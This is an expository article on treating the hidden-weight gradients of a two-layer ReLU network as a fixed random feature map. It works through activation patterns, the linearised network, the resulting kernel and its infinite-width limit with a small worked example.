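# Feature maps from ReLU activation patterns: gradients with respect to hidden weights as a linear predictor in a fixed random feature space

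## Two-layer ReLU networks, activation patterns and linear prediction

A two-layer ReLU network is one of the simplest neural networks that can represent a nonlinear function. It takes a list of numbers as input, forms many weighted sums of them, replaces every negative sum with zero, and combines the results in a final weighted sum. The function that replaces negative values with zero, max(0, t), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to known targets, usually by gradient descent, which moves the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

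The error is not a convex function of the hidden weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck far from a good solution. Very wide networks can avoid this problem if few hidden units switch between active and inactive during training. The gradient of the output with respect to one hidden unit's weights is the input times a constant when the unit is active, and zero when it is not. With few switches, the gradients at the random starting weights therefore work as a fixed set of features. The trained network then stays close to an ordinary linear regression on these features, which is a convex problem. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) ranks the theory behind this approximation among the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalise.

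### The network and the weights that training changes

Write W for the weight vectors w_1, …, w_m. On an input x, a vector of d numbers, the network's output is

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(0, w_r·x).

A hidden unit consists of a weight vector w_r and the ReLU applied to the inner product w_r·x. The width m is the number of hidden units. Each output weight a_r is +1 or −1, and the units have no biases (constants added inside the ReLU). A sum of m terms with random signs typically grows like √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size. Training starts from random weights W0. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) study this same network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. They draw every entry of each initial w_r from a standard normal distribution and choose each sign a_r by a fair coin flip.

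A network with two-dimensional inputs and four hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, the signs are a = (1, −1, 1, −1) and the starting weights are w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (0, 1), w3 = (−1, 2) and w4 = (1, −2). On the input x = (0.6, 0.8), the four inner products are 0.6, 0.8, 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the last one into 0, so the output is ½(0.6 − 0.8 + 1 − 0) = 0.4. On x' = (−0.6, 0.8), the inner products are −0.6, 0.8, 2.2 and −2.2, and the output is ½(0 − 0.8 + 2.2 − 0) = 0.7. If the target is 1 for x and 0 for x', training has to reverse the order of the two outputs, because the untrained network gives x' the larger one.

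In most of the theory, only W is trained, and the output signs stay fixed at their initial values. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, do this to simplify the analysis, and point out that the ReLU is positively homogeneous: for any c > 0, c·max(0, t) = max(0, ct). An output weight of 3 therefore has the same effect as an output weight of 1 on a hidden vector three times as long. Rescaling the hidden vector cannot change the sign of a_r, but a wide random network has plenty of units of both signs. Homogeneity shows that the same functions remain available, but not that gradient descent would pick the same one if it also trained the a_r. Du and colleagues offer some reassurance on that point, since their guarantee for training both layers together has the same convergence rate and requires only a logarithmic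 factor more width.

### How hidden units divide the input space

The gate of unit r on input x is the indicator 1{w_r·x > 0}, equal to 1 when the unit is active on x and 0 otherwise. (Some papers also count a unit as active when w_r·x = 0.) The activation pattern of x is the list of all m gates. Since max(0, w_r·x) is the gate times w_r·x, the output is the inner product of x with (1/√m) times the sum of a_r w_r over the active units, a vector that is the same for all inputs with the same pattern.

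The inputs with w_r·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to w_r (a line in two dimensions). The unit is active on the side towards which w_r points. The m hyperplanes cut the input space into cones, and the network is linear on each cone, as Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) set out for networks without biases in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*. Multiplying an input by a positive factor leaves its pattern unchanged and scales the output by the same factor.

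In the four-unit network, units 3 and 4 have opposite weight vectors and so share one line, x₂ = x₁/2. The other two lines are the coordinate axes. Three lines through the origin make six cones, here in order of the angle from the positive x₁ axis, with z = (0.96, 0.28) as a test input:

| Angle | Activation pattern | Output in this cone | Example input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 26.6° | (1, 1, 0, 1) | x₂/2 | z |
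| 26.6° to 90° | (1, 1, 1, 0) | x₂/2 | x |
| 90° to 180° | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (x₂ − x₁)/2 | x' |
| 180° to 206.6° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | x₂ − x₁/2 | |
| 206.6° to 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | x₂ − x₁/2 | |
| 270° to 360° | (1, 0, 0, 1) | x₂ | |

Only six of the sixteen conceivable patterns occur, and the network computes only four different linear functions on the six cones. Functions repeat because units 3 and 4 have opposite weights and opposite signs. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, the output has no kink where their gates change. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, warn against confusing activation regions, where the pattern is constant, with linear regions, where the network computes a single linear function. There are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions. For random weights, such a coincidence has probability zero, but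 it shows why the patterns matter in their own right. The network currently applies the same formula, x₂/2, to x and z, but a small change to w3 changes the output on x and not on z, and a small change to w4 changes the output on z and not on x. Training therefore depends on gates that cannot all be determined from the function the network currently computes.

The number of regions is a poor guide to what training does. For one hidden layer with biases and hyperplanes in general position, Hanin and Rolnick give the count as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, i) for i from 0 to d, which is 11 for four lines in the plane. (Without biases, m distinct lines divide the plane into 2m cones.) Almost every choice of weights gives the same count, so it would stay the same even if every gate on every training input changed.

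Conversely, a new pattern can appear without changing any gates at x, x' or z. Finkel and colleagues prove that a pair of opposite units is unstable: an arbitrarily small change to w4 can move unit 4's boundary off the line it shares with unit 3, opening a thin cone in which both units are active. The three inputs keep all their gates because they lie well away from that line. Pattern changes matter for training only when a hyperplane crosses a training input.

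### Feature maps, Gram matrices and kernels

A feature map φ turns an input x into a vector of numbers called features. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is the inner product ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, where θ is the vector of weights.

A car's stopping distance is the sum of the distance it covers before the driver reacts, which grows with the speed v, and the braking distance, which grows with v². Suitable features are therefore φ(v) = (v, v²). Suppose speed is measured in units of 10 metres per second, and the car needs 15 metres to stop from speed 1 and 40 metres from speed 2. The weights θ = (10, 5) fit both observations, and the prediction for speed 3 is 30 + 45 = 75 metres.

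We can also compute the same prediction without θ by using the kernel of the feature map. The kernel gives the inner product of the features of two inputs, here k(u, v) = uv + u²v². The Gram matrix contains the kernel's values for all pairs of training inputs, so it is n×n for n training inputs. Here its rows are (2, 6) and (6, 20). Solving the linear system with this matrix and the distances 15 and 40 on the right-hand side gives the coefficients 15 and −2.5. The prediction at speed 3 is then 15·k(3, 1) − 2.5·k(3, 2) = 15·12 − 2.5·42 = 75. The two methods agree because 15·φ(1) − 2.5·φ(2) = (10, 5), which is θ.

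Kernel methods are attractive when the feature vector is very long or infinite, because the size of the Gram matrix does not depend on the number of features. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of training inputs. To avoid this, Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, drew a fairly short random feature map whose inner products approximate a chosen kernel, then fitted a linear predictor to those features. One of their maps takes cosines of random projections of the input, and another records which cell of a randomly shifted grid the input falls in. Both maps are drawn once, before fitting, and fitting adjusts only the weights on the features.

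### Linear in the weights, nonlinear in the input

The word "linear" in "linear predictor" refers only to the weights. The stopping-distance predictor is linear in its weights but not in its input. Doubling both weights doubles every prediction, but doubling the speed from 1 to 2 increases the predicted distance from 15 metres to 40.

The ReLU network's output is linear in x for fixed weights and linear in W for fixed x, as long as no gate changes. Both have the same limit because weights and input enter each gate through the product w_r·x, and the gate changes when x crosses the hyperplane w_r·x = 0 or when a change in w_r moves that hyperplane past x. For the earlier input x = (0.6, 0.8), the output is 0.4. Adding (0, 1) to w1 raises the output by 0.4, and adding (0, 2) instead raises it by 0.8, as linearity requires. Unit 4 is inactive on x, and adding (0, 1) to w4 leaves the output unchanged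 because w4·x rises only from −1 to −0.2. Adding (0, 2) instead raises w4·x to 0.6, which opens the gate and lowers the output to 0.1.

Holding every gate at its starting value removes the exception. The resulting model, the linearised network, is linear in W however far the weights move, and in it neither change to w4 affects the output at x. It remains nonlinear in x, because different inputs have different starting gates. Li and Liang use the same construction and call it a "pseudo network". It is a special case of a general method that *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) describes. Expanding any model to first order around its random starting weights gives a model that is linear in the weights, with random features.

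### Output-layer features and hidden-layer features

The network yields random features in two ways, depending on which layer one trains.

If the hidden vectors w_r stay at their random values and only the output weights a_r change, the features are max(0, w_r·x)/√m, one per unit. For x = (0.6, 0.8) they are (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0). This model is exactly linear in the a_r however far they move, because training changes nothing inside a ReLU. Du and colleagues remark that finding the best output weights is a convex problem.

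If we now keep the signs a_r fixed and train the hidden vectors, the features become the gate times the input, scaled by a_r/√m, which gives d numbers per unit. For the same x, the four blocks are (0.3, 0.4), (−0.3, −0.4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0). A linear model built on these gradient features describes the real network only while few gates change. Du and colleagues note that either kind of training can bring the training error to zero, but the learned functions differ.

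Each hidden unit contributes one output-layer feature, which measures how far the input lies beyond the unit's hyperplane. It also contributes a block of hidden-layer features, which is a copy of the input if the input lies on the active side of the hyperplane and all zeros otherwise. With 1,000 units and 100 input dimensions, there are 1,000 output-layer features and 100,000 hidden-layer features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) observe in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that, in the linear model, fitting both sets of weights together gives nearly the same result as fitting the hidden-layer weights alone.

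Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) quantify the difference in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, assuming unlimited data and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a high dimension d. When the width lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with some margin at both ends, the output-layer features can fit the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree up to ℓ, and the hidden-layer features can fit the part up to degree ℓ + 1. With d = 100 and 1,000 units, the output-layer features can fit a linear function and the hidden-layer features a quadratic one. In their simulations with a quadratic target, the output-layer model did no better than a constant guess, while the error of the hidden-layer model appeared to fall towards zero as the sample grew. They shifted the ReLU's threshold away from zero because the plain ReLU is a linear function plus an even one and behaves as a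 special case. Most of the hidden-layer model's advantage probably comes from its larger number of trainable weights. An output-layer model with md units has as many trainable weights as a hidden-layer model with m units, and by the same theorem it can also fit the part up to degree ℓ + 1.

### Origins of the idea

Random features began as a way to save computing time. On a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht matched the 2.2% error of an exact kernel method in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. Ghorbani and colleagues trace the output-layer version back further, to work by Radford Neal in 1996. The hidden-layer version dates from 2018. In June of that year, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave its name to the kernel whose features are a network's gradients (the NTK). The paper proves that this kernel approaches a fixed limit as the width grows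 and stays there throughout training, but its theorem on training assumes a twice differentiable activation, which rules out the ReLU. In August, Li and Liang handled the ReLU by observing that the wider the network, the less likely any one gate on any one training input is to change in a given number of steps. The width they needed still grew as the desired error shrank. Later in 2018, Du and colleagues used the same observation and removed that dependence for the squared error, proving that a network of finite width reaches zero training error.

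To turn these results into a working method, one first differentiates the output with respect to each hidden unit's weights, stacks the gradients into a feature map, and fits a linear predictor to the features. The next steps are to prove that a trained network stays close to this predictor and to measure how close it stays at realistic widths. The last steps are to find out which functions the predictor cannot learn and to choose or learn better gates where the random ones are too weak.

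## Differentiating the output with respect to one hidden unit's weights

The weight vector w_r appears in only one term of the network's output, (a_r/√m)·max(0, w_r·x), so the other units drop out of the derivative. The number that enters the ReLU, u = w_r·x, is the unit's pre-activation. The slope of max(0, u) is 1 when u is positive and 0 when u is negative, and the gradient of u with respect to w_r is x. The chain rule multiplies these together:

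∂f/∂w_r = (a_r/√m) · 1{w_r·x > 0} · x.

The gate determines whether the unit's gradient on this input is nonzero. A nonzero gradient points along the input when a_r = 1 and opposite to it when a_r = −1, and the factor 1/√m scales its length. In the four-unit network, the input x = (0.6, 0.8) has the activation pattern (1, 1, 1, 0), and the formula gives the four blocks listed earlier: (0.3, 0.4), (−0.3, −0.4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0).

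The weights affect the gradient only through the gate. Units 1 and 3 have the same gradient on x, although their weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 2) and their pre-activations are 0.6 and 1. A barely active unit has as large a gradient as one far from its boundary, so the gradient does not show whether a gate is about to flip. For inputs of length 1, each active unit's gradient has length 1/√m. The gradient with respect to all m units' weights therefore has length at most 1 at any width, a bound that Ji and Telgarsky (2019) use in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*.

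Training the network requires the gradient of the loss, which here is half the sum of squared errors. Du and colleagues compute it by multiplying the output's gradient on each training input by the error on that input, then summing over the inputs. In the example, the errors are 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 on x and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 on x'. Unit 1 is active only on x, so its loss gradient is −0.6·(0.3, 0.4) = (−0.18, −0.24), and a descent step moves w1 towards x. Unit 4 is inactive on both training inputs, so its loss gradient is zero and its weights do not move. It therefore remains inactive on those inputs, and its weights stay at (1, −2) throughout training. However, unit 4 is active on the test input z = (0.96, 0.28), where it contributes −½·0.4 = −0.2 to the output both before and after training.

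### Inputs exactly on the boundary

At u = 0, the ReLU has a corner and no derivative. A line through the corner with any slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph, so any of these slopes is a reasonable substitute. Ji and Telgarsky use 0. Du and colleagues use 1 and describe their formula as a convenient notation for the update rule that people use in practice.

With Gaussian weights and a nonzero input, w_r·x is a normal random variable, so it equals zero with probability zero. An all-zero input puts every unit on its boundary, but the factor x then makes the gradient zero under either convention. With hand-picked weights, the convention can matter. For example, the input (1, 0) lies exactly on the boundary of unit 2, whose gradient there is (0, 0) under one convention and (−0.5, 0) under the other.

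Rounding can also produce exact zeros. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and data order. One copy used slope 0 at the corner, as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX do, and the other used slope 1. In exact arithmetic, the two would stay identical with probability one. In 32-bit arithmetic, they stayed identical until step 65, when a pre-activation came out as exactly zero and the copies began to differ. The smallest pre-activations in each batch were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the difference disappeared. Computing the gates in 64-bit arithmetic, or at least using one convention throughout, therefore helps make them reproducible.

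### Biases and output weights

A unit with a bias b_r is active when w_r·x + b_r > 0. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) writes the output of such a unit as its gate times w_r·x + b_r. The derivation above covers this case if we append a 1 to the input and b_r to the weight vector. For example, giving unit 3 a bias of −0.5 lowers its pre-activation on x from 1 to 0.5, so the unit stays active. Its gradient is ½·(0.6, 0.8, 1) = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), where the last entry belongs to the bias. The bias gradient is the gate times a_r/√m, so if only the biases are trained, the features are the gates scaled by these constants.

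For an output weight a_r, the gradient is the unit's activation divided by √m. Here are all three kinds of gradient for units 1 and 3 on x, with the biases at zero:

| Parameter | Gradient | Unit 1 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights w_r | (a_r/√m) · gate · x | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Bias b_r | (a_r/√m) · gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output weight a_r | max(0, w_r·x)/√m | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Only the output-weight gradient distinguishes the two units, because only it depends on the size of the pre-activation.

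### Leaky ReLUs and smooth activations

For another activation function σ, we replace the gate with the slope σ'(w_r·x). A leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive pre-activations and a small slope, such as 0.1, for negative ones. Unit 4 then has the gradient (−0.03, −0.04) on x instead of zero, so training on x can change its weights. The features still change only when a pre-activation changes sign, but they change by less, because the slope jumps by 0.9 instead of 1.

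With a smooth activation, the gate varies continuously. Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) use softplus, log(1 + e^u), as their guiding example in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. Its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), rises gradually from 0 to 1. On x, the slopes for the four units are about 0.65, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.27, compared with ReLU gates of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

The activation's smoothness affects how the features change during training. A ReLU unit's gradient on a given input stays constant until its gate flips, and then jumps. A softplus unit's gradient changes with almost every movement of its weights, but by an amount at most proportional to that movement. Du, Lee and colleagues use this bound to show that the Gram matrix stays stable during training, whereas a proof for the ReLU requires counting gate flips.

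### The output as an inner product with its gradient

The ReLU equals its gate times its input, max(0, u) = 1{u > 0}·u. Taking the inner product of a unit's gradient with its weight vector therefore gives

⟨∂f/∂w_r, w_r⟩ = (a_r/√m) · 1{w_r·x > 0} · (w_r·x) = (a_r/√m) · max(0, w_r·x),

which is the unit's contribution to the output. Adding up over all units, we get the identity that Ji and Telgarsky state for this network:

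⟨∇_W f(x; W), W⟩ = f(x; W).

In the example, the inner products of the four gradients with their weight vectors are 0.3, −0.4, 0.5 and 0. They add up to 0.4, which matches the output computed directly. The identity holds for any choice of ReLU slope at u = 0, because that slope is multiplied by zero.

The identity simplifies the first-order expansion of the network around its starting weights, which is f(x; W0) + ⟨∇_W f(x; W0), W − W0⟩. The gradient at W0 is the vector of gradient features φ(x), so the identity gives f(x; W0) = ⟨φ(x), W0⟩. This cancels the part of the second term that contains W0 and leaves

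⟨φ(x), W⟩.

The expansion has no constant term, and it is exactly the linearised network. Its value at W = W0 is the starting output. If we write the model in terms of the change in weights W − W0 instead, the starting output appears as a separate term.

The cancellation depends on the homogeneity of the ReLU. The leaky ReLU is also homogeneous, but softplus is not. At u = 0, softplus equals log 2, about 0.69, while its slope times u is 0, so its expansion generally keeps a constant term. The expansion of a ReLU network with nonzero biases that stay fixed during training also generally keeps a constant term, because scaling only the weights leaves the biases unchanged.

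The identity holds for every W, but the network is still nonlinear in W because the gradient depends on W through the gates. For example, the earlier step of (0, 2) opens unit 4's gate on x, which changes the unit's gradient from zero to (−0.3, −0.4). The inner product of this gradient with the new weights (1, 0) is −0.3, so the output drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

One can also freeze the gates at a later point in training. Ji and Telgarsky use the gradient at the current weights W_t to define the function ⟨∇_W f(x; W_t), W⟩, which equals the network's output at W = W_t. The function is linear in W, so a convex loss applied to it is convex in W. This lets them use convex optimisation methods at each step, even though the network's own loss is not convex.

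Since a_r² = 1, the identity also shows that the output-layer feature max(0, w_r·x)/√m is a_r times the inner product of unit r's gradient block with its starting weight vector. Every linear predictor on the output-layer features is therefore also a linear predictor on the gradient features. For the ReLU, this helps explain Misiakiewicz and Montanari's observation that fitting both sets of weights in the linear model gains little over fitting the hidden weights alone.

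### Checking the formula with finite differences

A standard way to test a gradient formula is to change one weight by a small amount ε and divide the change in output by ε. If we add 0.1 to the second entry of w3, its pre-activation on x rises from 1 to 1.08, and the output rises from 0.4 to 0.44. The quotient is 0.4, which matches the second entry of the gradient (0.3, 0.4).

For most functions, a finite-difference quotient is only approximate, and it becomes more accurate as ε shrinks until rounding error dominates. For a two-layer ReLU network, it is exact apart from rounding as long as no gate changes, so large steps are better than tiny ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, an output near 1 has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, which becomes about 0.1 after dividing by ε = 10⁻⁶. That is a quarter of the gradient entry in this example and far more than a typical entry in a wide network.

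The check is unreliable when the step crosses a gate boundary. For the second entry of w4, a step of 1 correctly gives a quotient of 0 on x, but the step of 2 that opens the gate gives (0.1 − 0.4)/2 = −0.15, which matches neither the gradient before the gate opens (0) nor the gradient after (−0.4). If a unit lies exactly on its boundary, shrinking the step does not help. A symmetric difference, which averages the quotients for a step up and a step down, then gives half the active gradient for any small ε.

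A wide network will almost always have some units too close to their boundaries. A standard normal pre-activation falls within a small distance δ of zero with probability about 0.8δ. With 10,000 units and 1,000 inputs of length 1, about eight of the ten million pre-activations lie within 10⁻⁶ of zero. One can catch these cases by comparing the unit's gate before and after each step. Changing one weight moves the pre-activation in a single direction, so if the gates agree, the step crossed no boundary and the difference quotient should match the formula up to rounding. If the gates differ, one discards the comparison or repeats it with a smaller step.

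### Gradients in deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its input. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write out the gradient for each layer. For one hidden unit, it is the product of three factors:

- the signal propagated back to the unit, which is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation;
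- the unit's own gate;
- the vector of activations in the previous layer.

With one hidden layer, the signal is the constant a_r/√m and the previous activations are the input x, which gives the earlier formula. In a deeper network, both depend on other units' gates, because the signal passes only through active units in later layers and the previous activations come only from active units in earlier ones.

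Ignoring scaling factors, suppose unit A feeds into units B and C with weights 2 and −3, and B and C both feed into the output with weight 1. When B is active and C is not, the signal at A is 2. When both are active, it is 2 − 3 = −1. Activating C therefore reverses the direction of the gradient with respect to A's weights, even if A's gate and inputs stay the same.

Rácz and Daróczy (2021), in *Gradient representations in ReLU networks as similarity functions*, write the gradient with respect to all the weights as a matrix times the input x. For fixed weights, this matrix is still the same for all inputs with the same activation pattern. But it also contains the weights of the other layers, so in a deep network the gradient changes during training even if no gate flips. With frozen gates, the output is a product of the weight matrices, so it is a polynomial of degree L in the weights if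 L layers are trainable. The linear approximation therefore neglects the higher-order terms as well as the flips.

The homogeneity identity also changes when several layers are trained. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* that the output equals the inner product of any one layer's weights with the gradient for those weights. Summing over L trained layers gives L times the output, so the first-order expansion around W0 is ⟨∇_W f(x; W0), W⟩ − (L − 1)·f(x; W0). The extra term vanishes if L = 1 or the initial output is zero. Li and colleagues make the initial output zero by pairing units in the last hidden layer that have equal incoming weights and opposite output signs. The signals propagated back from each pair then cancel exactly, so only the last hidden layer has nonzero gradient features at initialization.

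### Neural path features

Gradients in deep networks depend on both the gates and the weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separate the two by splitting the network into paths. A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It is active if all the gates along it are open. A path's neural path feature is its input coordinate if the path is active and zero otherwise, and its neural path value is the product of the weights along it. The network's output equals the inner product of the features and the values.

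*G-SGD* (2018) computed the output of a ReLU network path by path before Lakshminarayanan and Singh put everything that depends on the gates into one vector. A few closed gates can turn off most of the paths. In an example from *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025), the hidden layers have two, two and three units with gates (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so only two of the twelve paths through the hidden layers are active.

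The four-unit network has eight paths, one for each pair of an input coordinate and a hidden unit. On x, the path features are 0.6 and 0.8 for each of the three active units, and both are 0 for unit 4. These are the gradient features without the factor a_r/√m, so with one hidden layer the two constructions are the same up to sign and scale. With more layers, there are far more path features than gradient features. A network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 128 units and one output has about 150,000 weights, each with one gradient feature, but about 210 billion paths.

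We can compute the inner product of two inputs' path features without listing all these paths. It equals the inner product of the inputs times the number of paths from any one input coordinate that are active on both inputs. In a fully connected network, this number is the product over the layers of the number of units active on both inputs. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that if the gates are fixed and the trainable weights are random and independent of them, the inner products of the gradients approach a constant multiple of these path inner products as the width grows. The gates and the inputs therefore determine the limiting kernel.

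To test how much the gates matter in practice, they used two networks of the same shape. One computes the gates, and the other applies them with its own trainable weights, as in a deep version of a gated ReLU network. When they trained the gates in this arrangement, they replaced them with graded ones, because a hard gate has slope zero and would receive no gradient. They measured these test accuracies, in percent, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

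| Gates | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 96.0 | 67.1 |
| Learned in the separate network | 98.2 | 77.1 |
| Copied from a trained network and fixed | 97.8 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 98.1 | 80.3 |

New random weights could be trained to nearly the accuracy of the ordinary network when the gates came from a trained network. Random gates lowered accuracy only slightly on MNIST but by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the useful information in a trained network. The experiment supports the somewhat narrower claim that good gates are enough for new weights to be learned successfully, since the second network learned its weights from the same labels again.

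## Stacking the gradients into a fixed feature map

Placing the m gradient blocks end to end turns each input into a single vector of md numbers:

φ(x) = (1/√m) · (a_1·1{w_1·x > 0}·x, …, a_m·1{w_m·x > 0}·x).

With two input dimensions and four hidden units, the vector has eight entries. For the training inputs x = (0.6, 0.8) and x' = (−0.6, 0.8), the features are

φ(x) = (0.3, 0.4, −0.3, −0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0)

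φ(x') = (0, 0, 0.3, −0.4, −0.3, 0.4, 0, 0).

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses these vectors as the columns of an md × n matrix Z, with one column for each training input. If u is the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs and y is the list of targets, the gradient of the squared loss is Z(u − y). In the example, u − y = (−0.6, 0.7), so Z(u − y) = (−0.18, −0.24, 0.39, −0.04, −0.39, 0.04, 0, 0). The first two entries are the loss gradient for unit 1 found earlier. Units 2 and 3 have opposite gradients because their gates agree on both training inputs and their output signs differ.

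Arora and colleagues recompute Z from the current gates at every training step. To get a fixed feature map, we keep the gates from the starting weights instead. These gates are random because W0 is random, and the training data don't affect them. Once W0 is drawn, φ is a fixed function that we can evaluate on any input. For the test input z = (0.96, 0.28), it gives (0.48, 0.14, −0.48, −0.14, 0, 0, −0.48, −0.14).

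The lengths of the starting vectors don't affect the features, because a gate depends only on the direction of w_r. Gaussian starting vectors and random vectors of length 1 therefore produce the same distribution of features, so we can combine results that assume one or the other. The lengths still affect the starting output and how far a weight vector must move before a gate flips.

Z does not need to be stored. With 1,000 inputs, 100 dimensions and 10,000 units, it has a billion entries, which take up 4 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. Every entry can be computed from the inputs, the signs a_r and the gates, and the gates take up only 1.25 megabytes at one bit each.

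### The kernel counts shared active units

In the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x'), unit r contributes a_r²/m times its two gates times x·x'. Since a_r² = 1, the signs cancel, and the kernel is

K(x, x') = (x·x') · (share of units active on both inputs).

Units 2 and 3 are active on both training inputs, so K(x, x') = 0.28 · 2/4 = 0.14. The same formula gives K(x, x) = 0.75 and K(x', x') = 0.5, because three units are active on x and two on x'. The Gram matrix ZᵀZ therefore has rows (0.75, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.5).

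Changing a sign a_r negates one block of features on every input, and a linear predictor can compensate by negating the corresponding weights. The signs therefore do not affect which functions the predictor can represent, although they do affect the starting output ⟨φ(x), W0⟩.

### The limit at infinite width

As the width grows, the share of units active on both inputs approaches the probability that a random weight vector has a positive inner product with both. To find this probability, we only need the part of the weight vector that lies in the plane through x, x' and the origin. For a Gaussian vector, the direction of this part is uniform on a circle. The unit is active on x for directions within 90° of x, and active on x' for directions within 90° of x'. If the angle between the inputs is θ, these two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ, out of a full circle of 2π. The limiting kernel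 is therefore

K∞(x, x') = (x·x') · (π − θ)/(2π).

The angle between x and x' is about 73.7°, so the overlap is 106.3° out of 360°, or 29.5%. Multiplying by 0.28 gives about 0.083. Four units are too few to come close to this value consistently:

| Inputs | Inner product | Share active on both, width 4 | Kernel, width 4 | Kernel, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
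| x', x' | 1 | 2/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x, x' | 0.28 | 2/4 | 0.14 | 0.083 |
| x, z | 0.8 | 2/4 | 0.4 | 0.318 |
| x', z | −0.352 | 1/4 | −0.088 | −0.068 |

In the limit, two inputs pointing in the same direction share half of all units, and perpendicular inputs share a quarter. Opposite inputs share none, so their kernel is 0 even though their inner product is as negative as it can be.

### How quickly the kernel approaches its limit

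The share is an average of m independent yes-or-no outcomes, each with the same probability p. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average misses p by ε or more:

P(|share − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives an error below 1.36/√m with at least 95% probability. Halving the error requires four times the width. For inputs of length 1, about 18,400 units are enough to keep the error at or below 0.01. For x and x', the factor 0.28 also shrinks the error, so about 1,450 units are enough. These widths are conservative because the inequality holds for any p. For a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, where p = ½, a normal approximation gives about 9,600 units.

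The number of units needed grows slowly with the number of entries to be covered at once. The Gram matrix for 1,000 inputs has 500,500 distinct entries, and about 84,000 units keep all of them within 0.01 of their limits with 95% probability.

The eigenvalues are harder to control than the entries because small errors in the entries can add up. If every entry of an n×n matrix is off by ε, an eigenvalue can shift by as much as nε. Let λ0 be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix, which sets the guaranteed speed of training in the convergence proof. Du and colleagues prove that a width of order (n²/λ0²)·log(n/δ) keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the starting Gram matrix above ¾λ0 with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 inputs and λ0 = 0.1, this guarantee needs entries accurate to 0.000025, which takes about 13 billion units by Hoeffding's inequality.

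Most of this width comes from bounding the entries one at a time. Misiakiewicz and Montanari instead treat the Gram matrix as an average of m independent matrices, one for each hidden unit, and apply the matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error of such an average as a whole. They also measure the error relative to the limiting matrix in each direction, because its eigenvalues range from order n down to order 1. For well-spread inputs and n ≥ d, the relative error is at most a constant times

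√(n·log n/(md)) + n·log n/(md).

A relative error of 10% changes each eigenvalue, including the smallest, by at most 10%. The error still shrinks as 1/√m, but it is small once the number of features, md, exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, md equals n at 10 units, so the network needs a width of a moderate multiple of 10 instead of billions.

This bound does not require random inputs, but λ0 must not be close to zero and the inputs must not concentrate in a few directions. Photographs, for example, share a large component, their average brightness, unless one subtracts it first. With such a shared component, the matrix for a single unit can have an eigenvalue of order n instead of n/d, and the same argument then requires m rather than md to exceed n.

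### A feature map with the limiting kernel

The vector φ(x) has no limit as the width grows. It only gains more blocks, each of which is randomly either zero or a scaled copy of x. Ji and Telgarsky define a feature map whose kernel is exactly K∞ by indexing the blocks with the weight vector v itself instead of the unit's number r:

φ_x(v) = x·1{v·x > 0}.

The features of an input x now form a function φ_x that assigns a vector in R^d to every weight vector v. The inner product of φ_x and φ_x' is the average of φ_x(v)·φ_x'(v) over standard normal v. This equals x·x' times the probability that both gates are open, as in the derivation of K∞. The weights of a linear predictor also become a function, θ(v), and the prediction on x is the average of θ(v)·φ_x(v) over v.

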